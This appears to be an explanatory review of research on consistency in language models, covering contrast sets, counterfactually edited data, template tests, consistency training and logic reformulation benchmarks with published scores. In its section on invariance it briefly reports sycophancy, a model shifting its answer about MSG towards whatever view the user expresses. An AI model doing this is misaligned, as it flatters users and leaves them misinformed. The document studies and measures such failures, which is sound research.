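# Measuring and Improving Consistency in Language Models: Contrast Sets, Counterfactual Data and Consistency Training

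## What it means for a model's answers to be consistent

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions. Its answers are consistent when they relate to each other as the questions require. If one answer is that a rose is red and another is that the same rose is not red, the answers are inconsistent and at least one must be wrong. Researchers look for such failures by asking groups of related questions and comparing the answers. They try to reduce these failures by changing the training examples or how answers are scored during training. It is hard to tell whether such training removes inconsistency in general or only the kinds covered in training.

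Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a clear case of inconsistency in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the model whether the Ajay River lies south of Salar de Arizaro and, separately, whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the right answers are no and yes. The model answered no to both. It justified the first answer by comparing hemispheres, which is sound, and the second by arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable when read alone. Over 200 runs of each question, the model answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

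A model would score 99% on a test that included only the river question, and the problem would not show. Including both questions helps only partly, because accuracy is an average over single questions. Suppose a test has 100 reversed pairs, and a model gets 100 of the 200 questions right, for an accuracy of 50%. It may have gotten exactly one right in every pair, which means it gave the same answer to both questions each time and contradicted itself in all 100 pairs. Or it may have gotten both right in 50 pairs and both wrong in the other 50, in which case it never contradicted itself.

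### Three relations between questions

*Invariance* is the requirement that an answer stay the same when only the wording or an irrelevant detail changes. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, using sentences that end in a blank. A model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC is inconsistent. The requirement only makes sense when a question has one right answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model could name a different neighbour for each wording and be right both times. Elazar and colleagues left such questions out of their consistency measure.

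The irrelevant detail can also be the user's opinion. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models directly on consistency, gives an example about the flavouring MSG. When a user suggests that MSG is harmful, the model says yes and warns them not to eat too much of it. When a user suggests that it is safe, the model says yes and assures them that it is totally safe. This shift in the answer towards the view the user has expressed is called sycophancy. Because both replies begin with "yes", a test for consistency has to compare what they assert.

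A question and a small edit of it are in *contrast* when the edit changes the right answer. In one example from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), a model must decide which event came first in a sentence about a Colonel Collins, who followed a normal progression once NASA had picked her as an astronaut. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. A model that gives the same order for both sentences is wrong about one of them, and its answer evidently does not depend on the word that determines the order. Gardner and colleagues call a test example together with its edits a contrast set. Contrast tests catch answers that stay the same when they should change, which is the opposite of the fault that invariance tests catch.

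*Implication* holds when the answer to one question fixes the answer to another. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, in *Are Red Roses Red?*, write it as

$$(c, q, a) \rightarrow (c, q', a')$$

where c is the context (a picture or a paragraph), q and a are a question and its answer, and q′ and a′ are the implied question and its answer. If "What color is the rose?" gets "red", then "Is the rose red?" must get "yes". They show a model that looked at a photograph and correctly counted one bird. It then denied that there was one bird, affirmed that there were two, and denied that there were any. The ordinary test contained only the counting question, so the model got full marks for that photograph.

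These relations can overlap. For example, swapping the two names in the Ajay River question is a small edit that changes the right answer, and the answer to either version also determines the answer to the other.

### A general form

Pres and colleagues put all such requirements into one formula. Take some inputs x₁ to xₙ and the model's outputs y₁ to yₙ. Let R be a relation that may or may not hold among the inputs, and S a relation that may or may not hold among the outputs. The consistency function is

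$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})] - 1$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. "R → S" is false only when R holds between the inputs but S does not hold between the outputs. So φ is 0 when the model meets the requirement and −1 when it does not.

For the geography pair, R is the statement that x₂ is x₁ with the place names swapped, and S is the statement that one answer is yes and the other no. If both answers are no, R is true and S is false, so φ = −1. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, the useful measure is the average of φ over many runs. If every answer other than no was yes, Gemini's counts give a probability of 0.99 × 0.63 for two noes and 0.01 × 0.37 for two yeses. The average φ is then about −0.63, so the model would contradict itself on this pair in about 63% of runs. For two unrelated questions,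 R is false and φ is 0 whatever the answers are, so an average φ means little unless one knows how many of the inputs were related.

S needs to be chosen carefully. Pres and colleagues give a rule for factual statements: if x₁ contradicts x₂, the model's verdicts on them must also contradict each other. This works in their example, where the model has just learned that x₁ is true, but not for every pair of contradictory statements. "The rose is red" and "the rose is white" contradict each other, but both are false if the rose is yellow, and the rule would penalise a model for saying so.

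*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) had already set out a similar form with a pair of relations, P and Q, for evaluation. Pres and colleagues want φ in training as well. (They call the property "self-consistency", a name also in use for a different technique, described in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, which samples several responses to one question and returns the most frequent answer.)

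Pres and colleagues note that training usually raises either the probability of a given answer to a given question or the reward that a scoring function assigns to one response at a time. Both replies about MSG can earn a high reward this way, since each is agreeable and neither is absurd. The inconsistency shows only when the two replies are scored together. Pres and colleagues grant that consistency could still emerge from enough data with enough coverage, but they answer that developers have nearly used up the text they can easily obtain, and that sycophancy and factual contradictions persist. These points support trying another approach, but they do not establish that it should be joint scoring. A more practical argument is that judging whether two answers agree is often easier than producing the right answer, and often needs no answer key.

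They consider the objection that this approach only moves the difficulty into choosing φ and collecting related inputs, and reply that stating a relation is usually easier than specifying correct behaviour directly. That seems right for paraphrases but less so in general, as the yellow rose example suggests. They also accept that a model could satisfy φ in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts anything, so they would combine φ with an ordinary training objective (adding it as a penalty is known as consistency regularisation). They hope most of all that training on some consistency relations would teach a model to satisfy others, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones. They offer this as an analogy and report no experiment on it.

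### Consistent and wrong

φ does not depend on which answers are true. A model that places the Ajay River south of Salar de Arizaro, and denies that the salt flat is south of the river, gets both questions wrong and scores a perfect 0. The converse does hold, provided R and S are well chosen: a model whose answers are all right cannot be inconsistent. Any inconsistency therefore proves that there is an error somewhere, even when nobody knows the truth. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* relies on this for chess positions and for forecasts of future events, where no answer key exists at the time of the test.

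Invariance is especially easy to achieve without any knowledge. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a question's type, so it names the same network for every film or programme. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 and the most consistent real model they tested, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. The baseline would fail a contrast test because its answer stays the same when the right answer changes.

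Many published scores combine consistency with correctness. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each, such as "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and the same question under a double negation. A model passes a family, meaning a question and its four reformulations, only if it answers all five correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, without its optional reasoning step, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. Because the score requires correctness, a family can fail without containing a contradiction. In 38.6% of families (98.9% minus 60.3%), however, the model got the original right and at least one reformulation wrong, and those answers contradict each other. The gap varied a great deal between models. OpenAI's o4-mini, which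 the company built for step-by-step reasoning, passed 96.9% of families.

On the same benchmark, a model that always answered "Cannot be determined" would never contradict itself, but its caution would be useless. That answer is allowed, and it stays the expected answer when a question is negated. With its reasoning setting on high, GPT-5.4 gave it to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", and was wrong on all 119. The model gave this answer unevenly, so it was also inconsistent, but training that rewarded only agreement would not discourage it from giving the answer more often.

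### Training data, test data and spurious correlations

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a *loss*, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The examples used for this form the training set. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, which they have kept out of training, by comparing the model's answers with the *gold labels*, the answers that the dataset's creators consider correct. Developers train most of the models in this literature in two stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of text, and *fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task or a style of response.

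Researchers usually collect one body of examples and split it into training and test sets. Any peculiarity of the collection then ends up in both sets, and a model can score well by exploiting it. The best-documented case comes from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, SNLI, holds about 550,000 such pairs. Paid online workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

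*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers took shortcuts. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, a worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock; for neutral, that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family; and for contradiction, that she is not taking money for any of the sticks. Across the dataset, vague numbers are more common in entailment sentences, added purposes in neutral ones, and words like "nobody" and "never" in contradictions. "Cat" is also more common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

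A model can therefore predict the label without the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% from a much simpler classifier that uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. On four of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined, however, the hypothesis alone gave no advantage.

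A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in one dataset but is not part of the task. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, give a causal account in which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. For example, "The woman is not asleep" contains "not" but still follows from the caption about the bamboo seller. Some clues are harder to classify. Workers often wrote entailed sentences by replacing "dog" with "animal", and because a dog is an animal, a model that learns from such pairs learns something true along with the shortcut.

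Spurious correlations can make a model inconsistent. A model that uses only the hypothesis gives the same answer whenever the hypothesis is the same, so if an edit to the premise changes the label, the model must get at least one of the two versions wrong. It can score 69% on the ordinary test and fail every contrast pair of this kind. The problem remains when a language model writes the data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4.

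### Lines of work since 2018

The hypothesis-only studies appeared in 2018. That same year, *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presented rules that reword a question without changing its meaning, to reveal where a model's answer changes. Two training approaches followed in 2019. One added implied questions to the training set, and the other added counterfactually augmented data, which consists of examples that people have edited just enough to change the gold label. Contrast sets came in 2020. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues used a loss that penalises different answers to paraphrases, and by 2023 researchers were applying consistency checks to questions with no known answer.

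By 2025 several groups were fine-tuning chat models to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as they would without it, a method now called consistency training. In 2026 Pres and colleagues proposed their common framework, while other researchers asked whether consistency training can also strengthen unwanted behaviour. Work also continues on the original problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes an attempt to stop models from relying on the same clues in SNLI.

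## Writing contrast sets by hand

Gardner and colleagues devised contrast sets for datasets that contain clues like the ones in SNLI. They advise dataset builders to write the contrast sets before releasing the dataset. Once a dataset has been in use for a few years, researchers have already drawn conclusions from scores on it, and existing models may have shaped their ideas of what is hard.

### The procedure

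The builders first list the phenomena they want the dataset to test. For parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, the list might include phrases that could attach to more than one word. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" attaches to "ate", while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" attaches to "spaghetti". The builders then sample *seed examples* from the test set and, guided by the list, edit each one slightly, usually so that the gold label changes. They also record the kind of change made in each edit, called the *perturbation type*, so that they can later see which kinds a model gets wrong.

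Contrast set writers work without looking at any model's answers. A writer who sees a model fail tends to write more examples like the ones it failed on, and the test then measures that model's quirks. As the one exception, Gardner and colleagues let writers try a model on a handful of early edits to learn which phenomena are worth their time.

### Why small edits expose simple rules

SNLI has almost no entailed hypotheses that mention a cat, and Gardner and colleagues call this kind of absence a systematic gap. A model can treat every hypothesis that mentions a cat as not entailed and lose almost no accuracy on the test set. Collecting more examples in the same way would not help, because the new ones would have the same gap.

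A small edit can create an example on which a model's shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose a caption describes a dog on a beach and the hypothesis is that a cat is on a beach. Changing "dog" to "cat" in the caption makes the hypothesis true, but a model that has learned to reject hypotheses containing "cat" will still reject it. The main reason to keep edits small is that replacing the whole example would probably remove the clue the model relies on, and a wrong answer would then be harder to trace to that clue.

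Gardner and colleagues define the idea in terms of a *decision boundary*. The term usually means the surface that separates inputs with one label from inputs with another, but they use it for the full assignment of correct labels to inputs. The local decision boundary around a seed example x is the part of this assignment that lies close to x:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

Here x′ is another input, y′ is its correct label, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε sets how far away x′ may be. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this collection, typically one in which y′ differs from the label of x. If ŷ is the model's answer to x′, the model passes the set when

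$$\hat{y} = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

*Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right. In the published scores, each set includes the seed example.

These formulas are more exact than the practice, because nobody has a satisfactory distance d for sentences. Replacing "once" with "before" changes one word and reverses the order of two events, whereas a paraphrase can change most of the words and keep the meaning. Gardner and colleagues therefore leave the distance and the sampling to expert judgement. Two experts would write different edits for the same seed example, so a consistency score depends on the writers as well as the model.

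### Editing DROP and NLVR2

DROP is a dataset of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic with the numbers in a paragraph from Wikipedia. The paragraphs describe American football games, census results and wars. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, and their habits made some questions easy. The most common answer to a "how many" question is 2. When a question asks about the order of events, the events usually happened in the order the paragraph mentions them.

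Gardner and colleagues made three kinds of edits. First, they added reasoning steps. Many football questions already required several, such as finding the difference in yards between a team's first and last touchdowns, and the researchers used similar patterns in questions on the other topics. Second, they inverted the meaning of part of a question, for instance by changing "shortest" to "longest" or "how many countries" to "which countries". Third, they changed the order of events by editing the question or the passage, or by swapping the dates.

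Reversing the order in which a question names two events does not change which came first, so this edit tests invariance. Some edits to MATRES, the dataset with the sentence about Colonel Collins, also test invariance. For example, one moves the "once" clause to the front without changing the order of events. A contrast set written by this procedure therefore mostly tests whether answers change when they should, but some of its edits test whether answers stay the same.

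In NLVR2, a model receives a sentence and two photographs and must decide whether the sentence is true of them. The writers changed quantifiers ("at least one dog" to "exactly one dog"), numbers, entities (dogs to cats) and properties (a yellow dog to a green one). They also replaced photographs. For example, the sentence "There are more dogs on the left than on the right" is true if the left photograph shows two dogs and the right shows one, but becomes false if the right photograph is replaced with a picture of two dogs. Replacing a photograph exposes models that judge by the sentence alone, just as editing the premise in SNLI exposes models that judge by the hypothesis alone.

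### Results in 2020

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets already in use. For each dataset, they took a model at or near the best performance of the time, trained it on the unedited training set, and tested it on both the original and the edited examples.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Drop | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support or oppose a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |
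| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that require working out whom a word refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
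| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | How long, how often or in what order do events usually happen? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| DROP | Questions about the numbers in a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |

The rows are not directly comparable because they differ in dataset size, model, kind of edit and scoring. DROP and Quoref, for example, are scored with F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. Every model did worse on the edited examples, though, and scores fell the most on DROP.

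Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the DROP edits by type and found that the model scored 67.5 F1 where they had added reasoning steps, 53.2 where they had inverted the meaning, and 47.3 where they had reordered events. The added steps did the least damage, even though they make a question harder for anyone, because they followed patterns in the training data. Reordering removes a shortcut that the model could have learned from that data. This fits the argument about gaps, although only about 25 of the 100 edits involved reordering.

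### Are the edited examples just harder?

A drop could also mean that the edited examples are harder than the originals or more often mislabeled. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 test examples from each of four datasets, along with one edited version of each. Nobody answered examples they had written.

On IMDb, the human score went from 94.3 on the originals to 93.9 on the edits, while the model lost 9.6 points. People lost 1.2 points on PERSPECTRUM and the model lost 4.6, and on ROPES people lost 3.0 and the model 15.2. Difficulty explains little of the model's drop on these three datasets. Its role is less clear on Quoref, where the human score fell 6.8 points, from 95.2 to 88.4, almost half the model's loss of 15.1. Some of the human loss could be chance in a sample of this size, but harder or less certain questions may well account for some of the model's drop.

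They did not run the check on DROP, where it would have been most useful. They advise builders not to introduce new challenges, because a contrast set should test the dataset's original purpose more thoroughly. Adding reasoning steps partly conflicts with that advice, even when the steps follow patterns in the training data. The low score on reordered events is easier to interpret, because swapping two events does not obviously make a question harder.

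### Cost and authorship

Gardner and colleagues report that an edit took one to three minutes for most of the datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Film reviews took longer because a long review has to stay coherent after its opinion changes. Three people spent about 70 hours on 588 of them, or roughly seven minutes per review including the checks. Parsing took up to 15 minutes per edit because only a few sentences in the test set could take the desired change, and the annotator then had to find a natural-sounding phrase and redo part of the grammatical analysis. As a result, the parsing set has only 150 edits.

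*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* recommends that the people who built a dataset write its contrast sets themselves. They know which phenomena they meant it to test, and it is hard to explain to crowdworkers which edits fit the dataset's purpose. Writing contrast sets also takes little effort compared with building the dataset.

Crowdworkers' edits sometimes fail. In *CEBaB*, a collection of reviews, crowdworkers edited the opinion about the food or the service, and five other workers labelled each version. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examined 529 of these edits, including 89 that, according to most of the labellers, had not changed the intended label. The sample deliberately included every such failure, so the true failure rate is below the sample's 17%. A test that counted those edits as label-changing would penalise a model for correct answers.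 Two language models acting as judges caught 84% of the failures, but they also rejected half of the edits that people had found correct, partly for poor fluency. These results support having several people check each label, but they don't show that experts would have made fewer mistakes, because no experts edited the same reviews.

In 2020 Gardner and colleagues also advised against writing such edits automatically. They reasoned that moving an example across the decision boundary mostly requires a model that can already do the task. Many models now can do this. For instance, *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Google's Gemini to write 3,000 edited inference examples, and people checked 10% of them. However, edits written by models may be too easy. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), small classifiers often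 scored higher on edits by OpenAI's GPT-4o than on the original test set.

### How contrast sets differ from adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered until a particular model changes its answer, even though the right answer stays the same. It therefore tests invariance, whereas most edits in a contrast set change the right answer. People who write contrast sets also choose their edits without reference to any model, so the failure rate estimates how often a model goes wrong on edits of that kind. A collection of adversarial examples gives no such estimate, because it keeps only the edits that changed the model's answer.

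The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) illustrates the difference. Experts altered olympiad mathematics problems, sometimes keeping the answer the same and sometimes removing a premise so that the problem had no solution. On one problem without a solution, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. On another, whose answer was unchanged, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 70% to 20%. These results show that such failures exist in recent models, but the examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how common the failures are.

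Adversarial examples also depend on the right answer staying the same, and edits can easily change it. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) examines five programs that automatically alter text to fool a model. On MNLI, a large inference dataset, three of the programs changed the right label about 40% of the time, judging by GPT-4 labels that were wrong in an estimated 10–20% of cases. A model that changed its answer in those cases may have been correct. By the usual measure, one program fooled the older model GPT-2 XL 94.9% of the time. The figure dropped to 6% when Gupta and colleagues counted only edits that kept the label and got past a filter for altered text. Part of the drop is due to the filter, which they had trained on that program's output.

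### What passing and failing prove

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. If a model gets an edit wrong, it does not follow the correct decision boundary at that point. Like ordinary tests, though, contrast sets can't rule out errors on examples they leave out, so a model that gets every edit right may still get others wrong. It might handle the change from "once" to "before" but miss a change of tense, such as the one from "were watching the game" to "would be watching the game", which moves the watching from the past to the future. The consistency score is therefore an upper bound on how well the model does near the seed examples.

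A model's failures on a contrast set are evidence of a fault only if the labels are right. People disagreed with the labels of about 6% of the edited film reviews, so a model that fails a few per cent of them may have no fault. On the Quoref edits, people scored 88.4 and the model scored 55.4, a gap too wide for wrong labels to explain.

Passing a contrast set means even less if the model was trained on similar edits. Gardner and colleagues deliberately left contrast sets out of training because a model could learn new simple rules from the edits themselves. For example, if every edit that adds "not" reverses the label, a model can learn to reverse its answer whenever it finds an added "not". It could then score well on the same kind of edit using only this rule.

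### Newer models

The performance gap between original and edited examples has narrowed greatly on simple edits and has sometimes closed for the strongest models. It remains on edits that require a different way of solving the problem, and on tests that require a model to answer both examples in a pair correctly. The evidence is patchy because researchers have mostly changed the tests along with the models. The ten original sets have also been public since 2020, so later models may have been trained on them.

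*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which describes a broad suite of tests, uses only the BoolQ and IMDb sets, because few datasets have contrast sets, and keeps only the edits that change the answer. A year later, Gupta and colleagues gave most of the text-only sets to Flan-T5-11B, a Google model whose training had included the ordinary training data for these datasets. Consistency was much higher than in 2020 on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but it was high in absolute terms only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, the model scored higher than earlier models on the ordinary test, but its consistency did not rise as much. Asking it to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset. They also fine-tuned 19 models of various sizes. The best result on the edited IMDb film reviews was 95.7%, compared with 84.2% in 2020. The best result on the BoolQ contrast set was 79.3%,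 which was 9.9 points below the same model's score on the ordinary BoolQ test.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) tested chat models on the same two sets, as part of a suite based on the European Union's AI Act. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.7% on BoolQ and 98.5% on IMDb, and Meta's Llama 3-70B scored 80% and 54%. These scores are a poor measure of progress since 2020, because the suite shows the model the original item before the edited one. For BoolQ it also shows the correct answer to the original question, and the answer to the edited question is always the opposite, so a model could get full marks by reversing the answer it was shown. Mistral-7B scored 12% on IMDb, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have repeated its answer for the original review, or the scoring may have failed to recognise its replies.

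*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on recent hand-written edits. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 hard competition problems, changing as little text as possible while still changing the answer. They wrote two versions of each problem, a simple edit that the original method still solves and a hard edit that it does not. A second person checked every answer.

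| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The two models built for step-by-step reasoning lost almost nothing on the simple edits. Every model lost heavily on the hard edits, but these also make the problems more difficult, which Gardner and colleagues advise against, so the drop mixes two causes. Huang and colleagues tried to separate them by reading the wrong solutions. One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a fixed order, and the second must sit next to both of the others. The second presenter must therefore be in the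 middle, which happens in a third of consecutive seatings, so the answer becomes 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. Errors like this, where the model followed the original problem instead of the edited one, made up about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude's, in samples of 20 each. The rest were ordinary failures on harder mathematics. Both models are now well behind the best available.

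By 2026 the method had spread to new tasks. Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2025), in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, adapted it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, where each trial takes an experimenter's time. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) presents 416 items in mixed Hindi and English that test whether a model can distinguish text that uses misogynist language from text that only mentions or condemns it. Pair consistency ranged from about 0.68 to 1.000, the latter for a frontier model. The paper calls the perfect score an optimistic ceiling because the run was not naive, so the score is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

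A gap also remains in *SciTrue* (2026), which tested models on pairs of scientific claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 84.5 F1 on single claims but got both members right in only 69.9% of pairs. Much of that difference comes from the stricter scoring. If F1 is roughly the share of claims the model got right, and its errors fell at random, it would pass about 71% of pairs (0.845 × 0.845). A system can also raise its score by using the fact that the claims come in pairs, which is a risk for anyone designing such a test. In the same paper, a combination of models passed 73.0% of pairs when it judged each claim alone, and 93.5% after the researchers added a step that uses the pairing.

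## Generating test questions automatically

A program can produce related questions much faster than a person can write them, by filling the blanks in a template, applying a rule of logic to an existing question, or having a language model write paraphrases. People rarely read every generated question, and some have a different right answer from the one the test expects. A model that answers those questions correctly looks inconsistent.

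### Templates

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language software. The tester writes a sentence with blanks, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each blank. A program then writes out every combination, for example "I didn't love the food". All of these sentences are negative, so the tester can label them all at once. A language model can suggest words for the lists. For "I really ___ the flight", the 2019 model RoBERTa suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts such suggestions into positive and negative.

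Two kinds of CheckList test compare a model's answers with each other. Invariance tests make a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline. Directional tests specify only which way the answer may move. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment score more positive. A directional test is less strict than a contrast test, because the score may also stay the same, and it works on unlabelled tweets. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests that switched locations and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

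Templates also exposed errors that ordinary test sets had missed. A version of BERT trained to recognise duplicate questions was 91.1% accurate on the usual test. But it failed on 98.0% of template pairs that differed only in the words "before" and "after", such as "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

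A high failure rate on a template can come from a single weakness, because all the template's sentences share one construction. The rate does not show how often that construction occurs in real questions. A wrong label also affects every sentence the template produces. Ribeiro and colleagues print the example "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." with the label negative. This is probably a misprint, since RoBERTa failed only 3.0% of the questions of this form. If the test had used that label, it would have marked every correct answer wrong.

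Templates can also draw on a database of facts. Elazar and colleagues made their fill-in-the-blank sentences about *Seinfeld* and other subjects this way. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) uses such data to generate tests of negation, implication and mutual exclusion from facts such as "a golden retriever is a dog."

### Controlled Reformulation Testing

Rules of logic allow larger changes to a question, and a tester can see which rule causes a model to fail. For example, Gu and Chen built 350 question families, with 50 in each of seven categories, including syllogisms, nested negation and common fallacies about "if". They generated the original questions from templates and checked them all by hand before adding four reformulations to each. They also checked the reformulations, but did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed.

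Their example about rain shows the four main rules. Every version also states that it is raining.

| Version | Rule given | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | If it is raining, the ground is wet | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | As in the original | Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | Yes |
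| Negation flip | As in the original | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive voice | As in the original | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

The contrapositive of "if P, then Q" is the logically equivalent statement "if not Q, then not P". Gu and Chen included the passive voice as a control because it changes the wording but not the logic. As before, a model passes a family only if it gets all five versions right.

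| Model | Originals right | Families passed | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning on | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
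| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes, rather than changes of wording, cause the inconsistency. This fits the results for GPT-5.4-mini, which handled the passive voice almost perfectly but did badly on contrapositives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, did slightly worse on the passive voice than on contrapositives. The categories are also applied loosely. In the family about cats being mammals, the "contrapositive" asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, which is a sensible reformulation but not a contrapositive.

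Turning on GPT-5.4-mini's built-in reasoning raised its family score from 60.3% to 85.4%. With built-in reasoning off, asking it to think step by step raised the score only to 61.7%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

### Were the quantifier questions faulty or hard?

The larger GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of families both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its score rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation, from 84% to 98% on fallacies about "if", and from 86% to 100% on propositional logic, but it fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", which logicians call quantifiers. Without the quantifier category, GPT-5.4 passes 97.7% of families with reasoning and 85.7% without it, so the lack of an overall gain depends on the 50 families in that category.

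The collapse came from GPT-5.4's 119 "Cannot be determined" answers. Each of the 40 quantifier families it failed contains at least one of these answers. Gu and Chen attribute the answers to excessive caution. They print none of the quantifier questions, so readers cannot check whether the expected answers are right.

Such questions can have disputed answers when they infer "some" from "all". In everyday English, "all the guests are vegetarians" suggests that there are guests, so it seems to follow that some guests are vegetarians. In modern formal logic this does not follow, because the first sentence is also true when there are no guests. If the benchmark contains such inferences, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer, and a model that reasons for longer may be more likely to arrive at it.

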